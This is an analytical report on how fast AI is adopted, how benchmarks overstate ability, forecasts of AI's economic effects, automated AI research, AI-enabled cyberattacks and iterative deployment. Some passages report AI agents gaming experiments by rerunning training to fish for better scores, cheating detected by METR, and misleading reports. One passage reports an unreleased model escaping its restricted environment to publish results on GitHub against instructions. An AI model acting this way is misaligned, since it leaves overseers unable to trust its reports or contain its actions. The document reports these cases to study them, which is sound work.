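Coding agents, which carry out whole tasks instead of suggesting lines of code, have spread even faster inside AI companies. They use the same files and tools as programmers, which makes them the closest thing so far to a drop-in worker. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that OpenAI's internal spending on them has soared. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports that by November 2026 the company's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The jump in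 Anthropic's revenue early that year suggests that customers also bought coding agents quickly.

Results rose much less than use. In the GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, software releases grew far less than lines of code, and at other firms code review became the bottleneck. So even where agents fitted in easily, firms put only part of the overhang to use, because the rest of the job was no faster. Aschenbrenner could reply that coding agents are still intermediate models and that a true drop-in worker would also review and release the code. That is fair, but the boom then depends on an agent that can do nearly the whole job, and a forecaster who doubts that such an agent is close has little reason to expect a boom soon.

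### Falling prices

A lower price makes more tasks worth handing to AI. Researchers at Epoch AI track the "price of thought", the lowest cost at which any model reaches a given benchmark score. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that this price is falling 13-fold a year, four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023.

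In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok picked out an example from that report. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna could do about as well for $0.0004, which Tabarrok calculates as a 725-fold fall in under 18 months. If the price had fallen 13-fold a year, the total fall would have been less than 50-fold, so this case is far from typical. Earlier estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites figures from about 3-fold a year on one set of competition mathematics problems to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

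But the price of a benchmark score differs from the price of finished work. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses about 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers. It finds that prices fell roughly 10% a year when each model's price is compared with its own earlier price, as statistical agencies do for software. Adjusting for improvements in model quality raises the fall to just over 50%, still far less than Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold fall, or more than 90%. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI looks for the cheapest model that reaches a score, whereas Zhu follows prices across the market.

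The price buyers pay per completed task stopped falling altogether, because newer models use so many more tokens that the lower price per token doesn't help. Zhu also removed the benchmarks whose questions had probably leaked into training data. This barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the estimated yearly price decline by about two-thirds. Benchmark overstatement can therefore distort forecasts of cost as well as ability.

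Cheaper models speed up adoption only where the model's price is the obstacle. If running the model made up a fifth of a firm's deployment cost and integration the rest, a 13-fold price cut would reduce the total by less than 20%. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of a customised camera system.

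The researchers applied the same test to 414 visual tasks in the American economy. About 80% were technically possible to automate, but only 23%, weighted by wages, were worth automating. Costs had to fall exponentially for that share to rise linearly. The result predates today's general-purpose agents, which a firm can instruct in plain words, so customising probably costs less now. It's still a good explanation of how prices can fall sharply while adoption rises slowly.

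However, the same study gives a reason to expect a jump. If AI providers served whole industries, so that many small firms shared the cost of one system, automation would be worthwhile for as much as 88% of vision work, measured by wages. This would require a change in how companies sell the technology, but no improvement in its ability. The researchers expect an initial wave, as firms automate the work that is already profitable to automate, and then a slower phase in which job losses stay below the normal rate of job turnover. Use follows roughly the same path in the simple model after λ jumps.

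### Competition, recession and new rules

A firm that sees its rivals gain from AI has a reason to stop delaying adoption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that deployment will accelerate if organisations observe clear gains in productivity and competitive advantage. *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, from the European think tank CFG, reports that the language-learning company Duolingo already requires teams to show that AI can't do a job before they hire a person. It also cites a finding that organisations using AI advertise 12% fewer jobs unrelated to AI. These examples are weak evidence that competition will force other firms to follow, because they date from 2025 or earlier and show only what some firms chose.

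A recession could have a similar effect. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) presents a model in which weak demand reduces profits, firms replace staff with AI to save money, and the lost wages weaken demand further. Nobody has been able to test this with current AI, because the last recession on Chen's list was in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT.

When rules hold back a technology that is ready, adoption can rise quickly once they are relaxed. When the pandemic closed clinics in 2020, Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, relaxed its limits on remote appointments. The US health department counted about 53 million remote Medicare visits that year, up from about 840,000 in 2019. Fear of infection explains much of the rise, so a rule change alone would have had a smaller effect. But doctors and patients had owned phones and computers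 for years, and most switched within weeks once the rules and their needs changed.

Something similar could happen if a government settled who is liable for an AI system's mistakes, or let AI give legal advice without a lawyer. GPT-5's automatic choice of "thinking" models was a smaller example of the same effect.

A rush of adopters would also need enough computing power. Stewart reports an Epoch AI estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, but that is an upper bound and assumes they run on cheap models. If most firms wanted the strongest models, a chip shortage could spread adoption over several years, regardless of why they wanted to adopt.

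### Why the release might be spread out

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI will cross a capability threshold that leads to sudden effects. They think more capable AI would still face obstacles in products, training, organisations and law. They expect products that automate most tasks to become practical "at vastly different times in different sectors or jobs". They are also "extremely skeptical" that agents will be drop-in replacements that let firms skip careful testing and integration.

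If they are right about the timing, the economy never gets the whole shock in one year. Suppose the economy in the simple model consists of four equal sectors, each with an overhang of 4 units, and λ jumps to 1 in one sector every two years. Use in each sector rises by 2.9 units in the first year after its jump, but use across the economy never rises by more than about 1.5 units in a year, which is 50% more than normal. People in the affected sector would still face the full 2.9-unit rise.

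Chen's figures show that the obstacles differ between industries. Management consulting, with about $330 billion of American revenue a year, has few regulatory barriers, and clients can easily change supplier. Legal services, with about $370 billion, have licensing rules and a ban on unauthorised practice. Chen rates consulting as highly exposed to AI and legal services as having only low to moderate exposure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and money to integrate AI.

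In some sectors, better AI could slow adoption. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that could lose heavily from a security breach and has weak control over what its AI systems are allowed to do. More capable AI can do more damage with the same access, so beyond a certain level of potential loss, the firm's best choice is to use AI less as it improves. This result is theoretical, and the model would be wrong about such firms if they kept expanding their use of AI as it became more capable.

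There is some historical support for both sides. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that growth averaged less than 3% a year even during the Industrial Revolution. Yet once American factory owners had rebuilt their plants around electricity, manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast through the 1920s. This release of the overhang was quick compared with the wait, but it still took about a decade.

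Unlike a motor, which couldn't help its owner redesign the factory, a capable AI agent might help to redesign an office. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, describes the view that AI systems could overcome barriers to their own use, for example by adapting to each organisation and learning on the job. It concludes that present adoption figures can't show whether the transition will be slow or fast. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but a study of Danish labour data found hardly any effect through early 2024, and both findings are what one would expect at the start of either kind of transition.

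### What economists expect from rapid progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave a baseline forecast of the economy, based on the progress in AI ability they expected, and then forecasts that assumed slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030.

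In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches their cost and reliability. It can replace any freelance software engineer or paralegal, and robots can work in any home or factory. The researchers told respondents that the scenario described what AI could do and that rules or integration problems might delay its use, so respondents had to judge the speed of adoption themselves.

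The table shows each group's median forecasts, with the baseline first and the rapid scenario second. Growth is the average yearly change in American economic output, and participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Participation was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Group | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
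| Economists | 2.5% → 3.3% | 2.5% → 3.5% | 61.0% → 59.1% | 58.3% → 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% → 3.7% | 3.0% → 5.3% | 61.1% → 60.0% | 60.0% → 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% → 3.7% | 2.5% → 4.0% | 62.0% → 59.0% | 58.2% → 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% → 3.5% | 2.8% → 4.5% | 62.0% → 60.6% | 60.0% → 57.7% |

The baselines hardly depart from recent trends, although the average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress. Economists most often explained this by saying that the benefits would spread late and unevenly, as those of electricity, cars and personal computers did. In the simple model's terms, they expect a low λ.

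The AI experts expect the most growth in the rapid scenario and the largest fall in participation by 2050, while the public expects the smallest fall. Opinions differ more within each group than the medians do between groups. For 2045–2049, the economists' typical 80% range in the rapid scenario is 1% to 7% growth, and the AI experts' is 2.3% to 9.3%.

The economists forecast that labor force participation in 2050 will be 4.2 percentage points lower if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. That difference equals about 11 million people in today's adult population, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.

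Even in the rapid scenario, the gains would therefore arrive slowly, leaving the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' baseline. If firms achieved a gain of that size in five years instead of more than twenty, growth would be about 7% a year, the top of the economists' range. The comparison is rough, because part of the 25% would come from AI developed after 2030. But it suggests that people who expect ordinary growth and people who expect a shock can agree on AI's eventual effect and disagree only about its timing.

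Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. They answered before most of the 2026 results came out, so that figure may already be too low. Their forecasts of what would happen in the scenario should hold up better, since those are conditional on rapid progress.

Karger and colleagues also found that respondents disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would exist. Better benchmarks, or better corrections for overstatement, would therefore settle only the smaller part of the dispute. Evidence on how firms adopt the systems they already have would help with the disagreement about economic effects.

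### A stress test of fast adoption

Chen, an engineering researcher at New York University, examines the case that most economists consider unlikely. He presents his model as a stress test of what could break under severe conditions, not as a forecast. His starting point is that the best-paid fifth of Americans account for 47 to 65% of consumer spending and do the office work most exposed to AI. If their incomes fell by 10%, total consumption would fall by about 5 to 6.5%, even if nobody else's income fell.

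In the model, AI capability grows by 5%, 20% or 40% a year. AI can eventually automate about 60% of tasks, and firms adopt it for at most 80% of those, so AI eventually does roughly half of all tasks. Displaced workers spend less, and firms respond to weaker sales by automating faster. AI also creates new work for people, enough to balance the losses at 5% capability growth but not at 20%. The main simulations assume no government response.

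At 20% growth, consumption falls by 5 to 12% over ten years, compared with 5% in the 2007–2009 recession. At 40%, it falls by 15 to 30%. Measured output might not fall, because AI would still be producing goods and services even as people bought less. Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with randomly drawn parameters. In the typical run, new work absorbed the displaced workers, but in about 14% of runs demand fell short by more than 30%. That 14% depends on the parameter ranges Chen chose and is unrelated to the economists' 14% chance of rapid progress.

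Several of the model's assumptions make a bad outcome more likely, which is appropriate for a stress test. It assumes that owners of capital spend only 15 cents of each extra dollar, although studies estimate 30 to 40 cents, and Chen says the low figure strengthens the feedback. Cheaper goods could also let people buy more, but the simulations assume that this effect is weaker than the feedback. Chen's evidence on wages is weak. Pay in the occupations most exposed to AI grew more slowly than in others from 2019 to 2023, but this was also true before 2019, and the additional slowdown is too small to distinguish from chance.

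The mathematics has a more serious problem. Chen derives a rate of capability growth above which the downward spiral feeds itself. The derivation depends on an eigenvalue, a number that determines whether a small disturbance dies out or grows. In the printed formula, stronger feedback from falling demand makes disturbances die out faster, but the argument requires the opposite. The threshold is therefore unreliable, and the simulated losses are best read as illustrations of how a spiral might look.

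The assumption that matters most for the overhang is the speed of adoption. Chen uses an S-shaped curve,

d(t) = 0.8 / (1 + e^(−2(t − t0)))

where d is the share of automatable tasks that firms have actually automated, t is time in years and t0 is the midpoint of the change. On this curve, firms go from a tenth of their final level of adoption to nine-tenths in ln(81)/2, or about 2.2 years. In the Census data for February 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT came out, fewer than a fifth of American businesses had recently used AI. Halving the speed in Chen's curve would stretch the same change over 4.4 years, and at a tenth of the speed it would take 22 years, close to the gradual diffusion that most of the economists expect.

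## Risks that do not wait for the wider economy

Slow adoption would delay AI's effects on jobs, but it gives much less protection against risks that need only a few adopters. Mass job loss requires millions of firms to change how they work, while a serious cyberattack requires only one capable group and automated AI research only one company. The main uncertainty about cyberattacks and automated research is therefore how far benchmarks overstate what AI can do.

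### How many adopters a risk needs

In a simple model, each of n organisations that might use a new AI ability starts doing so at a rate of r per year, independently of the others. Half of them will be using it after about ln(2)/r years, while the first will start after an average of 1/(n · r) years.

If r is 0.25, half of all firms use the ability within 33 months. If ten hacking groups could use it for attacks, the first does so after about five months. In the table, both waits start on the date that a benchmark trend implies. The table assumes that a fourfold overstatement delays the ability by two doublings of the time horizon, or eight months.

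| Assumption | Half of all firms use it | First of ten groups uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark is accurate, r = 0.25 | 33 months | 5 months |
| Adoption is half as fast | 67 months | 10 months |
| Benchmark overstates ability fourfold | 41 months | 13 months |

Halving the speed of adoption delays firms by nearly three years but hackers by only five months. Benchmarks' overstatement of real-world usefulness delays both by eight months, so it matters more for hackers than slow adoption does. With a hundred hacker groups instead of ten, slower adoption would delay hackers by only about two weeks.

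The model probably overestimates the wait for the first adopter, who is usually more eager than the rest. An AI company can also use a new AI system in its own research before anyone else can buy it. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the vast majority of people he met at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley coded entirely through AI systems (Clark 2026, *Automating AI Research*). Three months earlier, fewer than a fifth of American businesses had recently used AI for any purpose. By September, OpenAI's agents were doing more than three workdays of work for every human workday, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn 2026).

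The number of adopters also affects how much harm a risk can do. One hacking group can attack only a limited number of targets, and a company that automates its research still needs other people to use the results before most of the economy changes. If a risk requires only a few adopters, the first incident is likely to come early, but the total damage won't necessarily be large.

### One company automating its own research

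In November 2026 OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

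These figures give a rough time horizon for real research work. Fitting METR's curve to the two bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. METR's benchmark horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months and has reached about a working week, around 18 times the October figure. If that ratio stayed fixed, it would delay a forecast date by about 17 months, assuming a four-month doubling time.

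The estimate is crude, because staff choose which tasks to hand over and may step in when an agent would have finished alone. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before OpenAI's September report needed at least one human intervention. Agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations and fixed infrastructure, and did little high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so the agents' contribution is hard to isolate. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI still calls people central to AI development, even though some of its researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI agents a day.

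Inventing a method is harder than finishing a task that a researcher has chosen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on AI chips, without internet access, to invent a way to improve an already trained model. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent method that human researchers had developed and neither model had seen. In that method, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

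Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% without counting how much its method slowed training. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave them a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in their training data but still fell short of it.

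The test covers a single method, so it can't show how often AI would fail at invention, but it shows why a company can't simply trust its AI researchers' reports. METR had a related problem when it measured Sol's time horizon in June. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the result depended heavily on how it treated that cheating.

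Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that has no automatic score. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when new data no longer resemble a model's training data. Agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips to write a publishable paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results on a six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

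The agents did all the engineering without help. They debugged rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't get past. The agents' research judgment was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

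Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they disclose this. But the grades were low enough that bias is unlikely to fully explain them.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for people who expect fast automation. It measures one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and interpret their results, on eight tasks such as choosing training data for a small language model. The AI under test only proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them. Each attempt had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent under the same limits, and took the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline.

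A model's score is the chip time the expert needed to reach a result, divided by the time the model needed to match it. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3x (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed about 17 hours to match what took the expert 40. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' scores have doubled every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before then.

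The quality of the models' final results grew much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months throughout the period. AI has therefore become much quicker at reaching what a good researcher would find in about a week, but its best results have improved at about the same pace as before. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the older Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12x to 0.54x. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had been able to see their scores.

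### Why the tests disagree

| Test | What the AI had to do | How the testers judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Finish tasks that researchers gave it | Company estimate of unaided completion | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks |
| Owen and Bye | Invent a training method | Test scores, with human checks | 15% of a human method's gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open research question | Grades from the original papers' authors | Two rejections |
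| Jaffe and Sherburn | Design experiments towards a fixed goal | Chip time needed to match an expert | 2.3x as efficient |

The age of the models explains only part of the difference. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, scored 0.84x on TasteVal, which means it was nearly as efficient as the best expert. So it could choose good experiments when it had a score to improve, but it failed badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer.

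Invention probably matters less to the difference than it first appears. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the AI submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature, but they found none among the experts' submissions either. Most of the experts combined known methods, as did the more successful models. People can evidently do good work on tasks like these without inventing anything, although invention may matter more in research projects, which usually take months.

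The implications for timelines depend on how much of an AI company's progress comes from improving a known score, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. As with coding, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the gain. If improving a known score is only half of the work, research can go at most twice as fast. TasteVal's three-month doubling time is therefore strong evidence of acceleration only if most research resembles its tasks.

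Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling rate into the AI Futures Project's model, assuming it applied to all research taste. With Kokotajlo's August settings, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance that improving taste alone would make each doubling of research speed faster than the last rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that choosing which problems to work on improves as fast as designing experiments for a given problem. The rejected papers are a reason to doubt that assumption.

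They also applied their result to an economic model of self-improving AI. When AI directed all the experiments and no research money went to people, progress could sustain itself across most of the plausible range. When people still received a third of the research budget, it could do so only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Automating the last part of research could therefore matter more than the steady gains before it.

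The evidence supports an early date for a company whose agents do most of the engineering and routine experiments, since OpenAI is already close to that. It supports a later and much more uncertain date for a company that no longer needs its researchers. Benchmarks still overstate how useful even the newest models are. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI gave these two models and four others real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, although the two lead its capability index.

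### Cyberattacks and the speed of defence

AI's ability to break into computer networks is less in doubt. In July 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.6's capability "High" in cybersecurity but lower in AI self-improvement. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. In every completed run, both models took over a simulated company network without human help, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done.

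The institute had hardened the network and not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network, so AI went from beating an easy target to beating the hardest one within eight months.

Several conditions limit what the result implies for real companies. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, which an attacker using a public model would have to get past. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a company with a good security team might notice the intrusion. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than intended. Even so, the institute says the result supports rating both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level above "High".

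Whether such an ability leads to widespread harm depends partly on how fast defenders move. During audits with OpenAI and Google models, security researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. The PHP project released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026).

Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks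 remain elusive* (October 2026).

Researchers working with AI found the flaws and reported them before any known attack, which gave defenders an important advantage. But working attacks appeared within five days of the fixes, a short time for every organisation that runs PHP to find its servers, test the update and install it. If a million sites were vulnerable and 99% installed the fix within five days, 10,000 would still be open to attack.

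Diffusion lag can therefore increase cyber risk. One person can write an attack, but a complete defence needs every vulnerable site to act, so slow organisations delay defence much more than attack. The better outcome in October may have depended on a few large organisations acting quickly and accepting limited service. We can't tell from one emergency whether that would work again, and quiet intrusions could have gone unreported.

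### When faster adoption beats better models

A country's strength in AI depends on how widely it uses AI as well as how good its models are. If one country's models are twice as useful for each task, but its rival uses AI on three times as many tasks, the rival gets 1.5 times the benefit. The country with weaker models benefits more when its proportional lead in adoption is larger than the other country's proportional lead in quality.

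In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models how such leads change over time. The model tracks separate gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their technology, how widely they deploy it, how much hardware they have and, in some versions, how much capital they have. Better technology makes it easier to deploy AI widely. Deployment then produces experience that improves the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware. These loops can widen a lead, while imitation and delays in building up capital tend to shrink it.

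Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some, the follower caught up. In others, the loops were strong enough to turn a modest early lead into lasting dominance, which Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage. This could happen without AI rapidly improving itself, because learning from deployment or reinvesting profits was enough.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows when a follower that adopts faster can also overtake the leader's technology. Let x be the leader's technical lead in years of AI progress. It changes at the rate

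dx/dt = s − δx + b(ax − D)

Here *s* is the extra progress the leader makes each year from better research, and *δ* is the share of its technical lead that imitation removes each year. The bracket is the leader's lead in deployment, in units of ten percentage points of the economy. Each year of technical lead adds *a* units because better models are easier to use, and the follower's greater willingness to adopt subtracts *D* units. Each unit of deployment lead adds *b* years of progress per year through learning.

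The table sets s at 0.2, a at 1 and D at 3, so the follower would deploy AI in 30 percentage points more of its economy if both countries had equally good models.

| Imitation, δ | Learning from deployment, b | Leader's initial lead | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 1 year | The follower overtakes after about 6 years |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 year | The lead shrinks to about three months and stays there |
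| 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 year | The follower overtakes after about 14 years |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 3 years | The lead keeps growing |

When imitation is easy (δ is greater than ab), the follower eventually overtakes if bD exceeds s, that is, if it learns more from its extra deployment than the leader gains from better research. When imitation is hard, the follower also has to start close enough behind. With the numbers in the last two rows, it overtakes only if the initial lead is less than two years. Otherwise the leader gets enough deployment from its better models that its lead grows.

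Automated AI research would make overtaking harder, because it would raise s for whichever country had it first. Sytsma finds that a follower can delay or avoid dominance that builds up through deployment and investment, especially if it acts while the gap is small. The follower can do much less once AI is rapidly improving itself. A chip shortage would also weaken the follower, since even willing firms can't deploy AI without enough chips to run it.

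Sytsma's model assumes AI that can fully replace human workers and that countries can deploy reliably. Current systems meet neither condition, so the model describes a possible later competition better than the present one. Because benchmarks overstate ability, the technical gap between leader and follower is also hard to measure today. If the leader's models are ahead mainly on tests, the real gap may be smaller than the gap in scores, and the follower's experience with real users may matter more.

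### Friction for attackers, laboratories and armies

Reliability still matters when there are only a few adopters. A hacking group can try again after a failed attack, but each attempt risks exposing it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the group caught and shut out with probability q, and otherwise lets it try again. The group's chance of succeeding before being caught is p/(p + q). If p is 5%, that chance is 83% when q is 1%, but only 20% when q is 20%.

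The UK AI Security Institute's test network had no defenders, so q was in effect zero. The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do but weak evidence of how often a real attack would succeed. Criminals also have to turn access into money, usually by negotiating with victims and hiding payments, and AI may not speed up those steps as much as it speeds up gaining access.

AI companies face a different problem because they have to check the work. Owen and Bye note that the misleading reports from Sol and Fable 5 would force researchers to check every result carefully, making the help less valuable. Jaffe and Sherburn also noticed that Fable 5.1, unlike the strongest human experts, rarely repeated an experiment to see whether an improvement was due to chance. A company whose agents ran ten times as many experiments could spend much of the extra effort finding out which results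 were real.

Militaries are probably the slowest of the three, because a defence ministry's many units have to train with the new tools, connect them to secure networks and agree on who is responsible for their mistakes. In 1940 France had tanks with thicker armour than most of Germany's, but Germany had concentrated its tanks in dedicated divisions and fitted them with radios, and France fell in six weeks. This supports Sytsma's point that deployment can outweigh quality. But Germany had spent years building and training those divisions, so a forecast of military use should allow a delay closer to a large firm's than a hacking group's.

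## What slow or limited deployment does to learning from experience

Slow deployment delays harm, but it also delays the experience developers need to learn how their systems fail. AI companies count on that experience in iterative deployment, where they release successive systems to users so that they can find and fix problems before stronger systems arrive. A company learns less if few people use each system or if it keeps its strongest one to itself.

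### The developers' case

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that a company can avoid having only "one shot to get it right" by deploying weaker versions first, and that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to see what AI does, adjust the economy and write rules. It adds that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes it hard to plan without experience.

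In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI now assumes that AI systems will become steadily more useful, and that it can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. If AI were instead going to leap suddenly from toy problems to world-changing ones, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with great caution, as OpenAI did when it at first held back its GPT-2 language model.

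The argument works only if people use each system widely, and in the settings that matter, before a much stronger one arrives. The lessons also have to carry over, and OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, raised a different objection, arguing that the 2025 statement subtly tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Both statements allow exceptions. The 2023 one says the risks of deployment might at some point outgrow the benefits, and the 2025 one mentions limiting some models to trusted users.

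OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is the newest statement of the idea and applies it to OpenAI's own staff, who had limited access to an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. The model did things that OpenAI's tests had not caught. In one case, it was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and made them public on GitHub. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of single actions. OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

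That is good evidence that using a model reveals faults that tests miss, although OpenAI gave no numbers. It also shows that experience with weaker models can be falsely reassuring. Earlier models had stopped when they hit such restrictions, so a developer who had seen only those models could have concluded that the restrictions worked.

### How much use it takes to see a rare failure

If a system fails with probability p on each task, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tasks is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that has to fall to 5%, so

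n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

A failure that occurs once in a million tasks takes about 3 million tasks to show up. If it occurs at that rate only in one setting, such as long unsupervised jobs, and that setting makes up a tenth of all use, it takes about 30 million tasks in total.

Someone also has to recognise the failure and report it. If s is the share of use that takes place in the relevant setting and r is the chance that a failure is reported, the number of tasks needed becomes 3/(p · s · r). The table uses invented volumes of use, with p at one in a million and s at a tenth.

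| Tasks a day | Wait if people report every failure | Wait if people report one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 7 hours | 30 days |
| 1 million | 30 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 300 days | 82 years |

Models don't stay current for 300 days. Anthropic's Mythos line, its strongest models for cybersecurity, went through four versions between April and November 2026, about one every 75 days. A company using a model for 100,000 tasks a day would have only about an even chance of seeing the failure in 75 days, even if it noticed every case. By the time it saw the failure, it might have already replaced the model.

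Targeted tests can make up for low volume. If testers can guess what provokes the failure and raise its rate to one in a hundred, they need about 300 trials instead of 30 million tasks. But they have to think of the right situation, and OpenAI's testers had not thought of the one in which its model published its results.

### Who can't see what

Use can fall short for three different reasons, and each hides different evidence from different people.

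| Reason for little use | What stays hidden | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Users are slow to adopt a released model | Accidents in fields that adopt late | Everyone, including the developer |
| The developer releases the model to a few | Ordinary use, and attackers' attempts at misuse | The public and most researchers, and partly the developer |
| Only the developer uses the model | Almost everything | Everyone outside, and sometimes the company's own leaders |

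Slow adoption of a released model harms learning least, because anyone can still buy access and test it. But it delays evidence from some fields more than others. Programmers and criminals adopt early, so coding errors and misuse come to light quickly. Mistakes in hospitals, courts and power companies appear only when those organisations start using the system for real work. People can also use a product without using its strongest model, as most ChatGPT users did when its "thinking" models came out.

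### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had no plans for a general release. It intended to deploy safeguards iteratively, trying out new ones on a less dangerous model first.

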